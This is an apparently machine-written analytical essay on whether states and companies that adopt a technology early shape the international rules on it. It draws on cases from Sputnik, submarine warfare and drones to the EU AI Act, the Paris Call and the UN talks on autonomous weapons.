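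This test is hard to meet for a state that hopes to make law by using a weapon first. One state's conduct does not count as extensive practice, so the first user depends on others to copy it or stay silent. It also has to explain in public why it thinks its conduct is lawful, which is difficult if the weapon is secret. The Court did accept that custom could form quickly if practice was consistent enough.

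### Whose practice counts

The phrase "specially affected" matters a great deal to military powers. In 2005 the International Committee of the Red Cross published a study of the rules of war it considered customary. Bellinger and Haynes (2007), the senior lawyers of the US State and Defense Departments, objected to its method in *A US government response to the International Committee of the Red Cross*. They said the study relied too much on military manuals and non-binding UN resolutions and too little on what armies did in battle. They also wanted it to give more weight to states with "a distinctive history of participation" in war.

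The United States had gone further in 1995, when the Court was considering whether nuclear weapons were lawful, by arguing that custom could not arise over the objection of the nuclear-armed states (quoted in Heller, 2018, *Specially-Affected States and the Formation of Custom*). The Court found no customary ban on using the weapons, partly because some states still firmly relied on nuclear deterrence, but it did not say that the practice of those states counted for more than that of other states.

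Many lawyers and governments reject the American reading, under which the states that lead in military AI would strongly influence any custom on its use. Sulaiman (2025), in *Specially Affected States and Custom Formation*, points out that the states specially affected in 1969 were those with adjacent coasts, whatever their power. The UN's International Law Commission likewise says that the term does not refer to relative power, and China and Pakistan have taken the same view. In the Red Cross study's examples, states developing laser weapons are specially affected by rules on lasers, and countries that need humanitarian aid or often provide it are specially affected by rules on aid.

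The legal scholar B.S. Chimni considers the doctrine a tool that lets rich countries give their own practice more weight. Heller thinks a coherent version would instead give the Global South significant power over customary law. On that view, a country whose villages are hit by drones has as good a claim to be specially affected as the country that flies the drones. This seems closer to the 1969 judgment, which refers to states' interests rather than their experience.

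Völkerrechtsblog's *Beyond Headcounts* (2025) proposes a compromise that would give more weight to states with long and open experience of the matter a rule governs, but only where several of them agree, so no single state would have a veto. Its main example is reprisals against civilians, which most states regard as unlawful. The United States and Britain have not accepted that custom forbids them in every case, although neither has openly carried out such reprisals for decades. By this method, the ban is not yet settled custom. Similarly, *The Specially-Affecting States Doctrine* (2018) describes the orthodox reading of the judgment as making acceptance by specially affected states necessary for a custom but not sufficient. Even a reading that favours first users therefore gives them much more power to delay a rule than to create one.

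### Sputnik and the right to fly overhead

States control the airspace above their territory, and in the 1950s nobody knew whether that control extended into space. President Eisenhower's administration hoped it did not, because the United States wanted to photograph the Soviet Union from orbit. On 4 October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. It passed over many countries, and no government protested. Four days later Donald Quarles, the deputy secretary of defense, noted after a talk with Eisenhower that the Russians had "done us a good turn, unintentionally", according to a history published by NASA. In a document described by the Eisenhower Foundation, Quarles also told the Cabinet that Sputnik had shown satellites could fly over other countries, which might weaken later Soviet objections.

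The silence had several causes. *Outer Space*, an encyclopedia entry on space law, explains that states had claimed the air because of security and commercial worries that did not yet seem relevant to space. Both superpowers had also announced scientific satellites in advance, and no country could have shot one down. The Soviet Union did object to aircraft, and in May 1960 it shot down an American U-2 spy plane over its territory.

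The Soviet Union wanted a rule that allowed Sputnik but not American spying. A declassified paper released by the NRO, the US agency that runs spy satellites, describes Soviet writers searching for a legal theory to support such a rule. The CIA's *Draft Report on Satellite Reconnaissance Programs* says the Soviet Union proposed a ban on reconnaissance satellites in a draft declaration of principles. American policy was to exclude any such ban, according to the State Department's *Record of Action at the 502d Meeting of the National Security Council*.

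The United States largely got its way. In December 1963 the UN General Assembly unanimously declared space free for all states to use. The Soviet bloc accepted a text without the ban on spying by satellite, although another paper released by the NRO suggests that it had not changed its mind. By then the Soviet Union had spy satellites of its own, so it had less reason to complain. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 made the freedom to use space binding. In 1972 the two superpowers promised not to interfere with the satellites they used to check each other's compliance with arms-control agreements.

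Sputnik is the best example of early practice quickly becoming law, but the first user got only part of the rule it wanted. The Soviet Union established that satellites could pass over other countries, but then could not stop the United States from using that freedom to spy. The United States, which reached orbit second, got the rule it had wanted from the start.

The speed of this change led the lawyer Bin Cheng to ask in 1965 whether custom could be "instant". Cheng argued that custom consists only of a shared belief about what the law is, so it can form as soon as states hold that belief. UN resolutions do not bind states by themselves, but in Cheng's view they could be evidence of that belief. The Court's 1969 judgment accepted that custom could form quickly but still required practice as well as belief. Cheng's theory would let states without advanced weapons make law by declaring what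 they believe it to be, which is one reason military powers insist on practice.

### Submarines and the rules of 1930 and 1936

Under the old rules of naval war, a warship had to stop and search a merchant ship, and could sink it only after getting everyone on board to safety. A submarine that surfaced to do this lost the advantage of surprise, and it had no room for a ship's crew. In the First World War, Germany became the first state to use submarines on a large scale against merchant shipping. From February 1917 its submarines sank ships without warning across wide areas, which helped bring the United States into the war.

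Germany's early use of submarines led to rules against the way it had used them. After Britain failed to get submarines outlawed, the naval powers applied the existing rules for surface warships to them, in a treaty signed in London in 1930 and a protocol of 1936. A submarine could not sink a merchant ship before putting passengers and crew in a place of safety, unless the ship refused to stop or resisted. Lifeboats counted as safe only if the weather was good enough and land or another ship was near. Nearly fifty states had accepted these rules by 1939, including Germany, Japan, Britain and the United States.

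The rules lasted only a short time once war began. On 3 September 1939, the day Britain declared war, a German submarine sank the liner *Athenia* without warning and killed more than a hundred people. The submarine's captain had broken orders, apparently because he mistook the liner for an armed warship. Germany then relaxed its orders step by step, and in August 1940 declared that it would sink any ship in a large zone around Britain. Britain had armed its merchant ships and told them to report submarines and, if possible, ram them, which made surfacing to give warning very dangerous for a submarine. In May 1940 Britain also let its submarines sink ships on sight between Denmark and Norway. The United States ordered unrestricted submarine warfare against Japan within hours of the attack on Pearl Harbor.

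Mazanec (2015), in *Why International Order in Cyberspace Is Not Inevitable*, found the same pattern with poison gas in the First World War and the bombing of cities in both world wars. States support a limit on a new weapon when they think it serves their interests. If an enemy breaks the limit while it is still new, they quickly abandon it and use the weapon themselves.

After the war the Nuremberg tribunal tried Admiral Karl Dönitz, who had commanded Germany's submarines. The judges found that he had broken the 1936 protocol, partly by having neutral ships sunk without warning in the declared zones. But they did not base his sentence on these violations, because Britain had issued its order of May 1940 and the American admiral Chester Nimitz had stated that the United States fought the same way in the Pacific. Because Germany's enemies had copied the practice, they had lost much of their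 ability to punish it.

The judges did not conclude that the practice had become lawful. States never repealed the protocol, and naval manuals still include its rules, though they allow attacks on merchant ships that sail in enemy convoys or otherwise help the enemy's war effort. Germany therefore did not get the permissive rule it would have wanted, even after every major navy had behaved as it did. Widespread violation of a rule does not create a new custom if few governments argue that the violation is lawful.

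### American drones and their imitators

The United States began firing missiles from drones in Afghanistan in 2001. In November 2002 it killed a group of al-Qaeda suspects in Yemen, far from any battlefield. Critics warned that other states would follow its example. World Politics Review's *Over the Horizon* discusses an article by the *New York Times* reporter Scott Shane, who suggested that an international norm was forming around American drone use. China, Russia and India might use their own drones against similar enemies, perhaps in Xinjiang or Chechnya.

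The lawyer Kenneth Anderson agreed that a drone race had begun but thought the United States had not caused it. In his view, better components had made the race inevitable, and another country would have taken the lead if the United States had held back. World Politics Review mostly agrees with Shane. It grants that China and Russia were developing drones before the American Predator showed what an armed drone could do, but holds that the American example made them try harder.

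The United States later tried to use its lead in drones to set rules for other countries. ASIL's *Exporting Armed Drones* describes the drone export policy that Washington announced in February 2015. Buyers had to obey international law, use force only with a lawful basis, train their operators properly, and refrain from using the drones for unlawful surveillance or force against their own people. The United States would normally refuse to sell its largest models, such as the Reaper. The State Department also planned to work with other countries to "shape international standards".

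In October 2016 the United States and dozens of other governments issued a political declaration on the export and use of armed drones. It called for respect for international law, attention to a buyer's record and more openness about sales. China and Israel, two of the main exporters, did not join. In 2020 the United States loosened its own export rules, partly because American manufacturers were losing sales.

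China sold armed drones to Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates, Iraq and others, including some countries that the United States had refused to supply. The Emirates flew Chinese drones in the wars in Yemen and Libya. In January 2020 one of them killed 26 cadets at a military academy in Tripoli, according to a BBC investigation. Turkey built its own drones, used them against Kurdish militants at home and then in Iraq and Syria, and sold them to many other countries. In 2022 an Ethiopian strike with a Turkish-made weapon killed more than fifty displaced people at a camp in Tigray. Iran supplied Russia with attack drones, which Russia has launched at Ukrainian cities.

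The United States did not get the care it had wanted from other exporters. It had also wanted acceptance of its own strikes, and had argued that a state may attack militants in another country whose government is unwilling or unable to stop them. Some governments have adopted this argument, while others reject it. Turkey used it in July 2015, when it told the UN Security Council that Syria was neither able nor willing to stop such threats.

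Washington could then hardly object in principle when Turkey struck the Kurdish fighters who were helping American troops in Syria. It complained mostly about the danger to its own soldiers and to the campaign against Islamic State. In October 2023 an American fighter shot down a Turkish drone that had come too close to US forces. But Turkey had been attacking Kurdish militants in Iraq since the 1980s, so it needed no American precedent to start. Drones made such strikes cheaper, and the precedent probably made them easier to justify.

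### Norms made by designers and operators

The political scientists Ingvild Bode and Hendrik Huelss think that studying only law misses much of early users' influence. Their 2022 book *Autonomous Weapons Systems and International Norms* defines norms broadly as understandings of what is appropriate. These can form without anyone intending it, as engineers design a weapon and soldiers train with it and use it, long before diplomats discuss it. For example, a military automates one task because a machine does it faster, and the smaller human role then becomes normal in its doctrine. Other armed forces buy similar systems and train their operators the same way. By the time governments negotiate, many of them already regard that degree of human control as acceptable.

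Their main evidence comes from air defence. For decades, armed forces have used systems that automatically detect, track and help select targets, because incoming missiles leave people little time to react. In 1988 the crew of the American cruiser *Vincennes*, which had the automated Aegis system, shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people. Aegis had correctly recorded that the aircraft was climbing, but the crew believed it was descending to attack. In 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, American Patriot batteries shot down a British and an American jet and killed three airmen. One cause was that the system had wrongly classified friendly aircraft as threats, and operators had only seconds to question it.

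Bode has argued from such cases that operators often lack the time, information or understanding to make a real decision, even when they formally approve each shot. Governments rarely treated this as a reason to limit automation. In international talks on autonomous weapons, some governments have called existing air-defence systems unproblematic or tried to exclude them from discussion. Practice with older weapons may thus have lowered the standard of human control for newer ones.

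This route to influence is more plausible than customary law, because it does not require a state to declare what it believes or other states to accept it. It also fits the argument of *International humanitarian law-making and new military technologies* (2022) that treaties on such weapons are unlikely because states have unequal access to the technology and therefore different interests. Governments turn instead to informal ways of making law, such as promoting their own interpretation of existing rules. The paper warns that even informal lawmaking is difficult when reliable information about new weapons is scarce.

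But the evidence is stronger on how armies behave than on what other governments feel obliged to accept. Many states use automated air defences and still want a treaty to limit autonomous weapons. Stopping a missile aimed at a ship is a special case, and the use of machines for that need not determine what people will tolerate when a machine hunts for soldiers in a town. The theory is also hard to test, because it does not specify how much practice creates a norm or how long a norm lasts. If norms come from purchasing and training, later adopters can help create them too, as Turkey did by selling drones to countries that the United States would not supply.

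### Treaties written without the main military powers

The bans on landmines and cluster munitions are the strongest evidence that a state need not lead in using a weapon to shape the law on it. Anti-personnel mines explode when someone steps on or near them, and they can kill for decades after a war. Project Ploughshares' *Regulating new tools of warfare* describes how slowly governments acted. Armies used the mines heavily in the Second World War, but the Geneva Conventions of 1949 did not ban them. A 1980 protocol to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) restricted but did not ban them, and many people considered it a failure.

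In October 1996 Canada invited governments that wanted a full ban on antipersonnel mines to negotiate one outside the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, where any state could block agreement. The negotiators met in Oslo in September 1997 and could decide by a two-thirds majority. The United States withdrew when it did not get the changes it asked for, including an exception for Korea. That December, 122 states signed the treaty, including heavily mined countries such as Cambodia and Angola and former producers such as Italy. The United States, Russia, China, India and Pakistan did not join. Norway led a similar process on cluster munitions, which scatter small bombs over a wide area and often leave many unexploded. It produced a ban in 2008, again without the United States, Russia and China.

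The landmine treaty changed the conduct of some countries that never joined it. Legal trade in the mines almost ended, and most of the countries that had produced them stopped. The United States never joined, but it banned exports in 1992, stopped production in 1997 and has hardly used the mines since the 1991 Gulf War. Some of these steps came before the treaty, so campaigners and changing military needs were also partly responsible. Recorded deaths and injuries from mines and other leftover explosives fell from more than 9,000 in 1999 to about 3,500 in 2013.

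Other non-members kept using mines when they thought they needed them. India and Pakistan laid large numbers along their border in 2001 and 2002, Myanmar's army has used them for years, and Russia has laid them across Ukraine since 2022. By 2024 annual casualties had risen above 6,000. That November the United States agreed to supply mines to Ukraine, even though Ukraine was a member of the treaty.

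The ban on cluster munitions had a weaker effect. In 2016, the last American manufacturer stopped making them, and Saudi Arabia said it would stop using its British-made ones in Yemen. But Russia has used them heavily in Ukraine, Ukraine has used them too, and the United States began sending Ukraine its own in July 2023. Project Ploughshares wrote in 2021 that both weapons, once considered indispensable, were now "widely rejected", which was true of most governments but not of those preparing for a large land war.

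Fear of such a war then led some members to leave. In March 2025, Lithuania became the first country to leave the cluster munition treaty. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania gave notice in June 2025 that they would leave the landmine treaty, Finland and Poland followed that summer, and all five had left by February 2026. The governments said that Russia had become more dangerous and that their armies needed the same weapons as a possible invader. Ukraine announced that it was suspending the landmine treaty, although the treaty does not let a state at war complete a withdrawal until the fighting ends.

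These withdrawals resemble what happened to the submarine rules, except that the five countries left before anyone had attacked them. Russia made them think that keeping the ban was too dangerous, but did not persuade them that mines were lawful. It now faces neighbours that can lay mines against its troops. About 160 states remain in the treaty, including Norway, which also borders Russia but decided to stay.

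## Does a lead in digital technology decide civilian standards and regulations?

Governments and companies write far more rules for civilian technology than for weapons, so civilian rules are a better test of how much influence a technological lead gives a state. A state may influence these rules because its companies lead the industry, because it regulated early, or because foreign companies need its customers. People who advise early adoption usually attribute this influence to the lead. The United States has led most digital industries and has a huge market, but it has seldom regulated early. The European Union also has a huge market and often regulates early, but its companies rarely lead.

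### Who writes product standards

In *The Privatization of Regulation in the World Economy*, published in The Regulatory Review, the political scientists Tim Büthe and Walter Mattli summarise their study of three private organisations that write international rules. Two of them, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), produce about 85% of international product standards. The third, the International Accounting Standards Board, writes the rules for company accounts in more than a hundred countries. These bodies keep few records, so Büthe and Mattli surveyed more than two thousand firms and conducted more than two hundred interviews.

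European interests tended to win on product standards and American interests on financial standards. Büthe and Mattli attribute this to how each side organised itself at home. A company can influence a standard most easily before the committee settles on a draft, so it needs to hear about the work early. Its delegates also carry more weight if everyone from their country supports the same position. Most European countries have one main standards body, such as Germany's DIN, which passes news to firms and settles their disagreements before the international meeting. The United States has hundreds of competing standards organisations for products, so an American company might hear about a project late or end up arguing against another American company. In accounting, the Americans, unlike the Europeans, had a single authoritative body.

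An earlier article, *Setting International Standards* (Mattli and Büthe, 2003), used game theory to explain why timing matters. Every country gains from a common standard, but each prefers its own, because the others then pay to switch. Once one side commits to a draft, the other usually does better by accepting it than by holding out. The advantage therefore comes from being first in the committee rather than first to build the product. Mattli and Büthe found that who moved first depended critically on how well national institutions fit with international ones, and that this fit was largely accidental.

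If a technological lead decided standards, American companies should not have lost so often on product standards around 2000, when they led the world in computing. The finance result is weaker evidence, because the United States also had the largest capital markets and might have won through economic power alone. Europe also had a voting advantage in ISO, where each national body has one vote, so the European countries together can outvote the United States many times over. Büthe and Mattli's explanation is still better than one based on technology, but they may attribute to domestic organisation some of the influence that came from the voting rules.

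China has since become much more active. *Standards Development Organisations in an era of strategic competition* (Barrett, 2024) counts the committees and working groups that each country leads at ISO. China's total rose from 21 in 1998 to 373 in 2023. Countries with more patents tend to lead more of these groups, so technological strength does seem to help. But European countries, especially Germany, lead more than their patents would predict, while the United States, China, Japan and South Korea lead fewer. India published the third-highest number of scientific papers in 2022 but led only 24 groups in 2024.

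Leadership posts are an imperfect measure of influence, because a committee's leader may not get the standard it wants, and ISO does not publish the votes. A study for the US government, cited by Barrett, found that participants backed by the Chinese state had gained little effective influence at ISO and the IEC. In telecommunications, by contrast, Chinese companies' share of contributions to standards work at the International Telecommunication Union rose from 4% in 2002 to 55% by 2021, although other participants complained that many Chinese proposals were poor.

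A leading company has a much bigger advantage when the market chooses a standard than when a committee writes it. In November 2024 Anthropic published the Model Context Protocol, a common way to connect AI models to other software and data. OpenAI and Google adopted it within half a year, without waiting for an international committee. The White House hopes American companies will set this kind of standard, and being early clearly helped here. But the protocol covers only how programs connect, so a government that wants to restrict what they do with people's data still has to write a law.

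### Why early rules are weak and later ones change little

In *A theory of international technology regulation*, Rabitz (2025) tries to explain why international rules so often disappoint. When a technology is new, the few states that have it want to keep the benefits, while other states worry about the risks or want a share. Nobody knows what the technology will do, so governments struggle to judge what they would give up by accepting a rule. They therefore agree only on declarations, guidelines and other non-binding texts.

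Both obstacles shrink as the technology spreads and evidence accumulates, so binding agreements become easier to reach. By then, however, companies, public agencies and early guidelines have developed around the technology. This lock-in makes a new approach expensive, so states mostly turn the existing guidelines into law.

If Rabitz is right, today's weak guidelines may become the starting point for a later treaty, so a state has good reason to help write them. That does not mean the state must also lead in the technology. Rabitz expects the most capable states to want rules that leave them free to use their capabilities, so they may use their influence mainly to keep the guidelines weak.

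One of Rabitz's two cases is synthetic biology, the design or redesign of living things. A few industrialised countries and China do most of the research. The World Health Organization has issued non-binding guidelines on genetically modified mosquitoes, and members of the Convention on Biological Diversity have passed non-binding decisions that mostly repeat earlier agreements. Countries that do little research have asked for access to the technology or protection from its risks. The United States has resisted rules that might weaken its companies' intellectual property or require burdensome risk assessments of their products.

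The other case is nuclear power. Four countries built the first reactors in the 1950s, and 32 countries had working reactors by 2024. The International Atomic Energy Agency issued non-binding safety standards in 1978. After the Chernobyl disaster in 1986, governments quickly agreed on treaties about reporting accidents and helping the countries affected, and in 1994 they made some of the existing technical guidance binding. But the 1994 convention's rules on reporting and compliance are weak, and it does not clearly oblige a state to close an unsafe reactor. Rabitz takes the modest response to such a large disaster as evidence of lock-in.

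Each of these cases illustrates only half of the theory. Synthetic biology is too new to show whether weak rules harden without changing, and Rabitz uses nuclear power mainly to show what happens late. Both cases also depend on a judgement about what states would have agreed to without the obstacles, which nobody can observe. The early history of nuclear power doesn't fit the theory perfectly either, because by 1963 states had signed binding treaties on who pays for an accident. A simpler explanation for the weak safety rules is that governments with reactors never wanted foreigners to have authority over them. Two cases can show that the mechanism is plausible, but not how often it operates or whether lock-in matters more than self-interest.

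AI meets the conditions Rabitz gives for weak early rules. According to *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), a UN scientific panel reported in 2026 that the United States had about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China had about 15%. In consultations before a UN conference on AI that July, governments said their first priority was help with building their own capacity, while most of the other groups put safety first.

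### Internet names and personal data

The United States turned a technical lead into lasting influence over internet names. The domain name system, which translates a website's name into a numerical address, depends on a single master list of name endings such as .com and .fr. Researchers built the system under US government contracts. In 1998 the Commerce Department chose a new Californian non-profit, ICANN, to manage it, but kept the power to approve every change to the list.

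Many governments objected. At a UN summit in 2005, China, Brazil and others wanted an international body to take over, and the European Union also asked for a larger role for governments. The United States was able to refuse because it already controlled the list. Another country could have set up a rival list, but the same name might then have led its people to a different website from everybody else. In 2013 Edward Snowden's disclosures about American surveillance made US control much harder to defend, and the Commerce Department gave it up on 1 October 2016. The department set the terms of the handover and ruled out any successor run by governments. ICANN stayed in California and answers to companies, engineers, users and governments.

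This is good evidence that being early can bring decades of influence. But the United States got that influence by controlling the one list that everyone needed, not just by having the best internet companies. No AI company controls anything comparable, since customers can switch between models and download some of them. Advanced chips are the nearest equivalent, but several countries share control of their supply.

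American control of domain names also gave Washington little influence over how companies treated their users' data. The European Union had more, although few of the largest internet companies were European. Its General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018, applies to foreign companies that serve people in the EU, and regulators can fine a company up to 4% of its worldwide turnover. Microsoft extended the law's main rights to its consumer customers worldwide. The legal scholar Anu Bradford calls this the Brussels effect, in which companies follow a strict rule worldwide when they cannot give up the market that imposes it and find it expensive to run a separate version elsewhere.

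Other governments also had a reason to copy the law. Companies can move personal data freely from the EU to any country whose data protection the European Commission judges adequate. Japan added safeguards for European data and received this status in January 2019. Brazil passed a similar law in 2018, and Thailand and Kenya did so in 2019.

The Brussels effect has limits. Shortly before the GDPR took effect, Facebook moved about 1.5 billion non-European users from its Irish terms of service to its American ones so that the law would not cover them. The US Congress has never passed a comparable law. China's 2021 personal data law borrowed much from the GDPR but left the state with broad access to data. Regulating early would also have achieved much less without the EU's large market. Sweden passed the first national data protection law in 1973, but a country of eight million people could hardly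 have made foreign companies change their products worldwide.

### Who copied the EU's AI law

The European Commission hopes to repeat this success. The Commission's *AI Act* calls the EU's law the first legal framework on AI and promises that it will give Europe a leading role globally. The law bans a few uses of AI and places heavy duties on "high-risk" ones, such as software that screens job applicants. It was the first law to cover AI so broadly, but China had regulated parts of the field earlier. Chinese rules on recommendation algorithms took effect in March 2022 and rules on generative AI in August 2023, a year before the EU's act entered into force.

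South Korea is the most important country to have followed the EU's approach. Its AI law, which took effect in January 2026, sets special duties for "high-impact" systems. The largest fine is 30 million won (about $20,000), whereas the EU can fine a company up to 7% of its worldwide turnover for the worst violations. Vietnam and Kazakhstan passed laws in late 2025 that also sort AI systems by risk, and Brazil's Senate approved a similar bill in December 2024. By contrast, Japan's 2025 law has no penalties, Canada's AI bill lapsed in January 2025, and Britain has no general AI law.

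The EU's AI Act has spread less than its data law, and other countries have borrowed the Act's risk categories more readily than its penalties. Sorting risks into levels is a common way to regulate, so a similar law is not always a copy. Countries also have less incentive to copy the AI Act, because adopting the EU's data rules can bring freer data flows and the Act offers no equivalent reward.

The EU has postponed the most demanding parts of its own law. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*, reports that duties for stand-alone high-risk systems will begin on 2 December 2027, 16 months later than planned. Some other high-risk rules will not apply until August 2028. South Korea therefore began applying its version of these rules nearly two years before the EU will apply the originals.

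The EU's changes to the AI Act simplified duties for smaller organisations but tightened restrictions on sexual deepfakes made without consent and on AI-generated images of child abuse, according to ALFIE's *EU AI Act implementation*. The EU did not postpone the duty to tell people when they are dealing with AI, which took effect in August 2026. Vera Lúcia Raposo, who thinks the act overregulates, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and accuses Brussels of only buying time (Raposo, 2026, *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*).

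The delay came partly because companies still lacked the technical standards that would set out how to comply. The European committee responsible did not get its first standard approved until 2026. Büthe and Mattli found that well-organised standards bodies had served Europe well, but in this case those bodies could not produce standards as quickly as the law required.

Regulating early also meant guessing what would matter. The Commission's 2021 proposal had no chapter on general-purpose models such as those behind ChatGPT. Lawmakers added one during the negotiations, as European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025) explains. This chapter may have influenced the leading developers more than the original rules have. In 2025 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models, while Meta refused. The signatories had good commercial reasons, since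 Europe is a large market and the code helps them comply with the law there. But companies can also treat Europe separately, as Meta did in 2024 when it withheld some models from the EU and blamed unpredictable regulation. A company that can do this cheaply has little reason to follow European rules everywhere.

### American exports and China's new organisation

The United States is trying to gain influence by selling its technology, as its AI Action Plan proposed. In December 2025 it also launched Pax Silica, a partnership to secure supplies of chips, minerals and AI. Ten partners, including Germany and the EU, joined around the time of a summit in June 2026, bringing the total to 24. At the summit, the United States and 34 other countries signed a statement supporting a pro-growth approach to AI.

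The Pax Silica declaration is not binding. Tanner and colleagues summarise a July 2026 discussion among policy specialists, several of whom questioned what Pax Silica had to offer without a public plan. After the US government suspended Fable 5 that June, many Pax Silica members wanted assurances that they would keep their access to American models. A supplier that can cut off its customers has power over them, but using that power gives them a reason to find other suppliers. Some companies were already turning to Chinese models or combining them with American ones.

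The United States also has few domestic AI rules for others to copy. An executive order of June 2026 set up a voluntary scheme in which developers give the government up to 30 days' access to certain frontier models before release. The order expressly rejects mandatory licences. A foreign government can buy American AI and still regulate it with European-style rules.

China has founded the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Premier Li Qiang proposed it in 2025, and 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. President Xi Jinping presented it as a response to the Global South, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). China's legislature ratified the agreement on 6 November (Xinhua, 2026, *China passes law against cross-border corruption*). By then WAICO had 38 founding members, and China was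 the first to approve the agreement, according to EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement*.

Ten of WAICO's first 29 members are African countries, and the others include Russia, Brazil and twelve Asian countries (Stan, 2026, *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai*). Some of the specialists whom Tanner and colleagues summarise dismissed the organisation as mostly an exercise in appearances, with no Western members, few African ones and no clear commitments. They were wrong about African membership, but their doubt about commitments is fairer, because the founding agreement sets broad aims, such as making AI safe and fair, and the organisation has yet to produce rules. China has so far helped other countries more by releasing open-weight models than through diplomacy, and people who download a Chinese model do not have to adopt Chinese regulations.

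Kazakhstan joined the US-led Pax Silica a month before becoming a founding member of the Chinese-led WAICO, and its domestic law classifies AI by risk, much as the EU's does. If many countries can combine American chips, membership of a Chinese-led organisation and European legal categories, supplying the technology will not give the United States or China much control over those countries' laws.

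### The Paris Call

On 9 November 2026 President Emmanuel Macron of France hosted a meeting that produced the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The first signatories were France, Canada, Finland, Norway, the Netherlands and Bahrain, along with ten companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and France's Mistral (Prime Minister of Canada, 2026, *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security*). By the next day Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone had joined (Government of the Netherlands, 2026, *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security*). The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the discussions, but the United States did not sign. Neither did China, Google or Meta (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*).

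The signatories promise to develop a common framework for evaluating frontier models, publish non-sensitive findings and share information about serious incidents. Developers also promise to be able to shut down models within their control, including during training. But they only have to support independent evaluation "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements". The declaration sets no common limit on risk, and the French safety group CeSIA complained that it was too weak.

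Rabitz's theory predicts a text like this, a non-binding promise close to what companies already do, because few actors have the technology and its effects are uncertain. The signatories are less expected. France got a text on frontier models without leading in them, and the leading developers helped to shape it by signing for themselves. If a later treaty reuses this wording, OpenAI and Anthropic will have had more influence on it than the US government, which stayed out. Washington might still force changes by making them a condition of joining, as it did with the rules for seabed mining.

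## What influence have the leading military AI powers had on the rules so far?

Since 2014, governments have met in Geneva to discuss rules for autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). The states that now lead in military AI have taken part throughout, so if early adopters shape the rules for AI, their influence should be visible in these talks. The CCW's 128 members decide by consensus, so each has a veto.

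### Twelve years of talks in Geneva

When diplomats first met informally to discuss autonomous weapons in May 2014, only a handful of states, including Pakistan and Cuba, wanted a ban. A formal group of government experts took over in 2017, with an Indian ambassador as its first chair. By 2019 the group had agreed that the law of war applies to these weapons and that people must remain responsible for using them, because "accountability cannot be transferred to machines". *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026) counts these among the group's core principles. But the principles are not binding and do not specify how much a machine may do alone.

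Many states wanted the CCW's review conference in December 2021 to start negotiating a treaty. The United States, Russia, Britain, India and Israel were among those opposed, as Kahn reported in *The world just blew a 'historic opportunity' to stop killer robots* (2021). The United States offered a non-binding code of conduct instead. Two years later the members compromised and gave the experts until 2026 to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", which left open whether the instrument would be binding.

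The group's Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, then introduced a draft and updated it as the talks went on. It followed a two-tier plan that had been gaining support, under which states would ban autonomous weapons that nobody could use lawfully and restrict the rest. Much of the argument in 2025 was about definitions, because they determine which weapons a rule covers. Most states wanted to drop the word "lethal", since a rule on lethal weapons might not cover a machine that only wounds people or destroys property. China, Israel, Russia and the United States insisted on keeping it. India, Japan and Singapore wanted the definition to cover only weapons that identify, select and engage targets, so that the rules would not accidentally include guided missiles.

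The chair also proposed that states should keep "context-appropriate human control and judgment". The phrase borrows from "meaningful human control", which supporters of a treaty had long asked for, and from "appropriate levels of human judgment", which is required by the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, first issued in 2012. Most states accepted it, though India and Israel had reservations. Austria and Pakistan argued that the law already requires such control, while the United States considered it useful guidance rather than an existing legal duty.

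The experts finished their report in September 2026. American and Russian diplomats spent nearly 15 hours revising it on the last day, according to IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026), which summarises accounts by The Washington Post and Human Rights Watch. They removed requirements that the weapons be "predictable" and "reliable", that states consider ethics, and that people review AI-identified targets before an attack. The final report also omits earlier references to design and development, and to records that would let investigators work out why a system chose a target.

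The deleted rule on reviewing targets would have affected current operations. In the first 24 hours of the war with Iran, Claude reportedly helped the US military identify nearly 1,000 targets.

The two powers did not get everything they wanted. The report still says that compliance with international law requires human control and judgment, which is closer to the position Austria defended in 2025 than to the American one.

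### Why the two sides disagree

Supporters of a treaty argue that the law of war assumes a person chooses the targets. A commander has to tell soldiers from civilians and weigh the likely harm to civilians against the military gain. If software makes that choice badly, investigators may not be able to find out why, or whom to hold responsible. According to Jurist, most governments at the 2026 conference held that existing law was not designed for automated targeting decisions.

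Russia argues that existing law already governs autonomous weapons, and that the talks must balance humanitarian concerns against defence needs. The United States prefers voluntary norms. In 2018 it told the expert group that autonomy could protect civilians, for example through munitions that guide themselves more accurately or disarm if they miss. Israel has made similar arguments. India has called a treaty premature, and in 2023 was one of very few states to vote against Austria's first UN resolution on autonomous weapons.

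Since 2018, China has said it supports a ban on using fully autonomous weapons, but it defines them as weapons that, among other things, nobody can stop after launch. Few armies would want such a weapon, so the ban would do little to restrict China.

The opponents are right that an indiscriminate weapon is already unlawful, whether or not a machine aims it. But states could not agree in 2025 on whether existing law requires human control at all, so a government that wants to rely on existing law is in practice choosing to leave the central legal question about these weapons unanswered.

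Self-interest also explains much of the leading powers' stance on the rules. According to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), Russia and the United States want more freedom to develop autonomous weapons. The Pentagon set up an Autonomous Warfare Command in October 2026, a month before the review conference.

### How "negotiate" became "elaborate"

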